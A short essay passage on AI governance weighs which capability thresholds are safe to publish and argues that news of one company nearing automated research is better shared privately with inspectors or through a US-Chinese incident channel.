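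Whether to publish a threshold should depend mainly on what a rival could do with the information. The number of chips needed to match last year's best model is fairly safe to publish. It applies to everyone equally, other laboratories can check it, and governments can use it to see when they will need a new way to inspect, yet it doesn't show anyone whom to attack. It would be safer still to announce a joint inspection at the same time, so that rivals don't first hear of the threshold as a deadline.

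News that one particular company is three months from automating its research is much more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but their model leaves out agreements, which need some of that knowledge. Governments could limit the harm by sharing such news privately, with inspectors or through the new US-Chinese incident channel. A government warned privately can still decide to speed up its own AI development, but it doesn't have to respond the same day in front of investors, voters and every other competitor.
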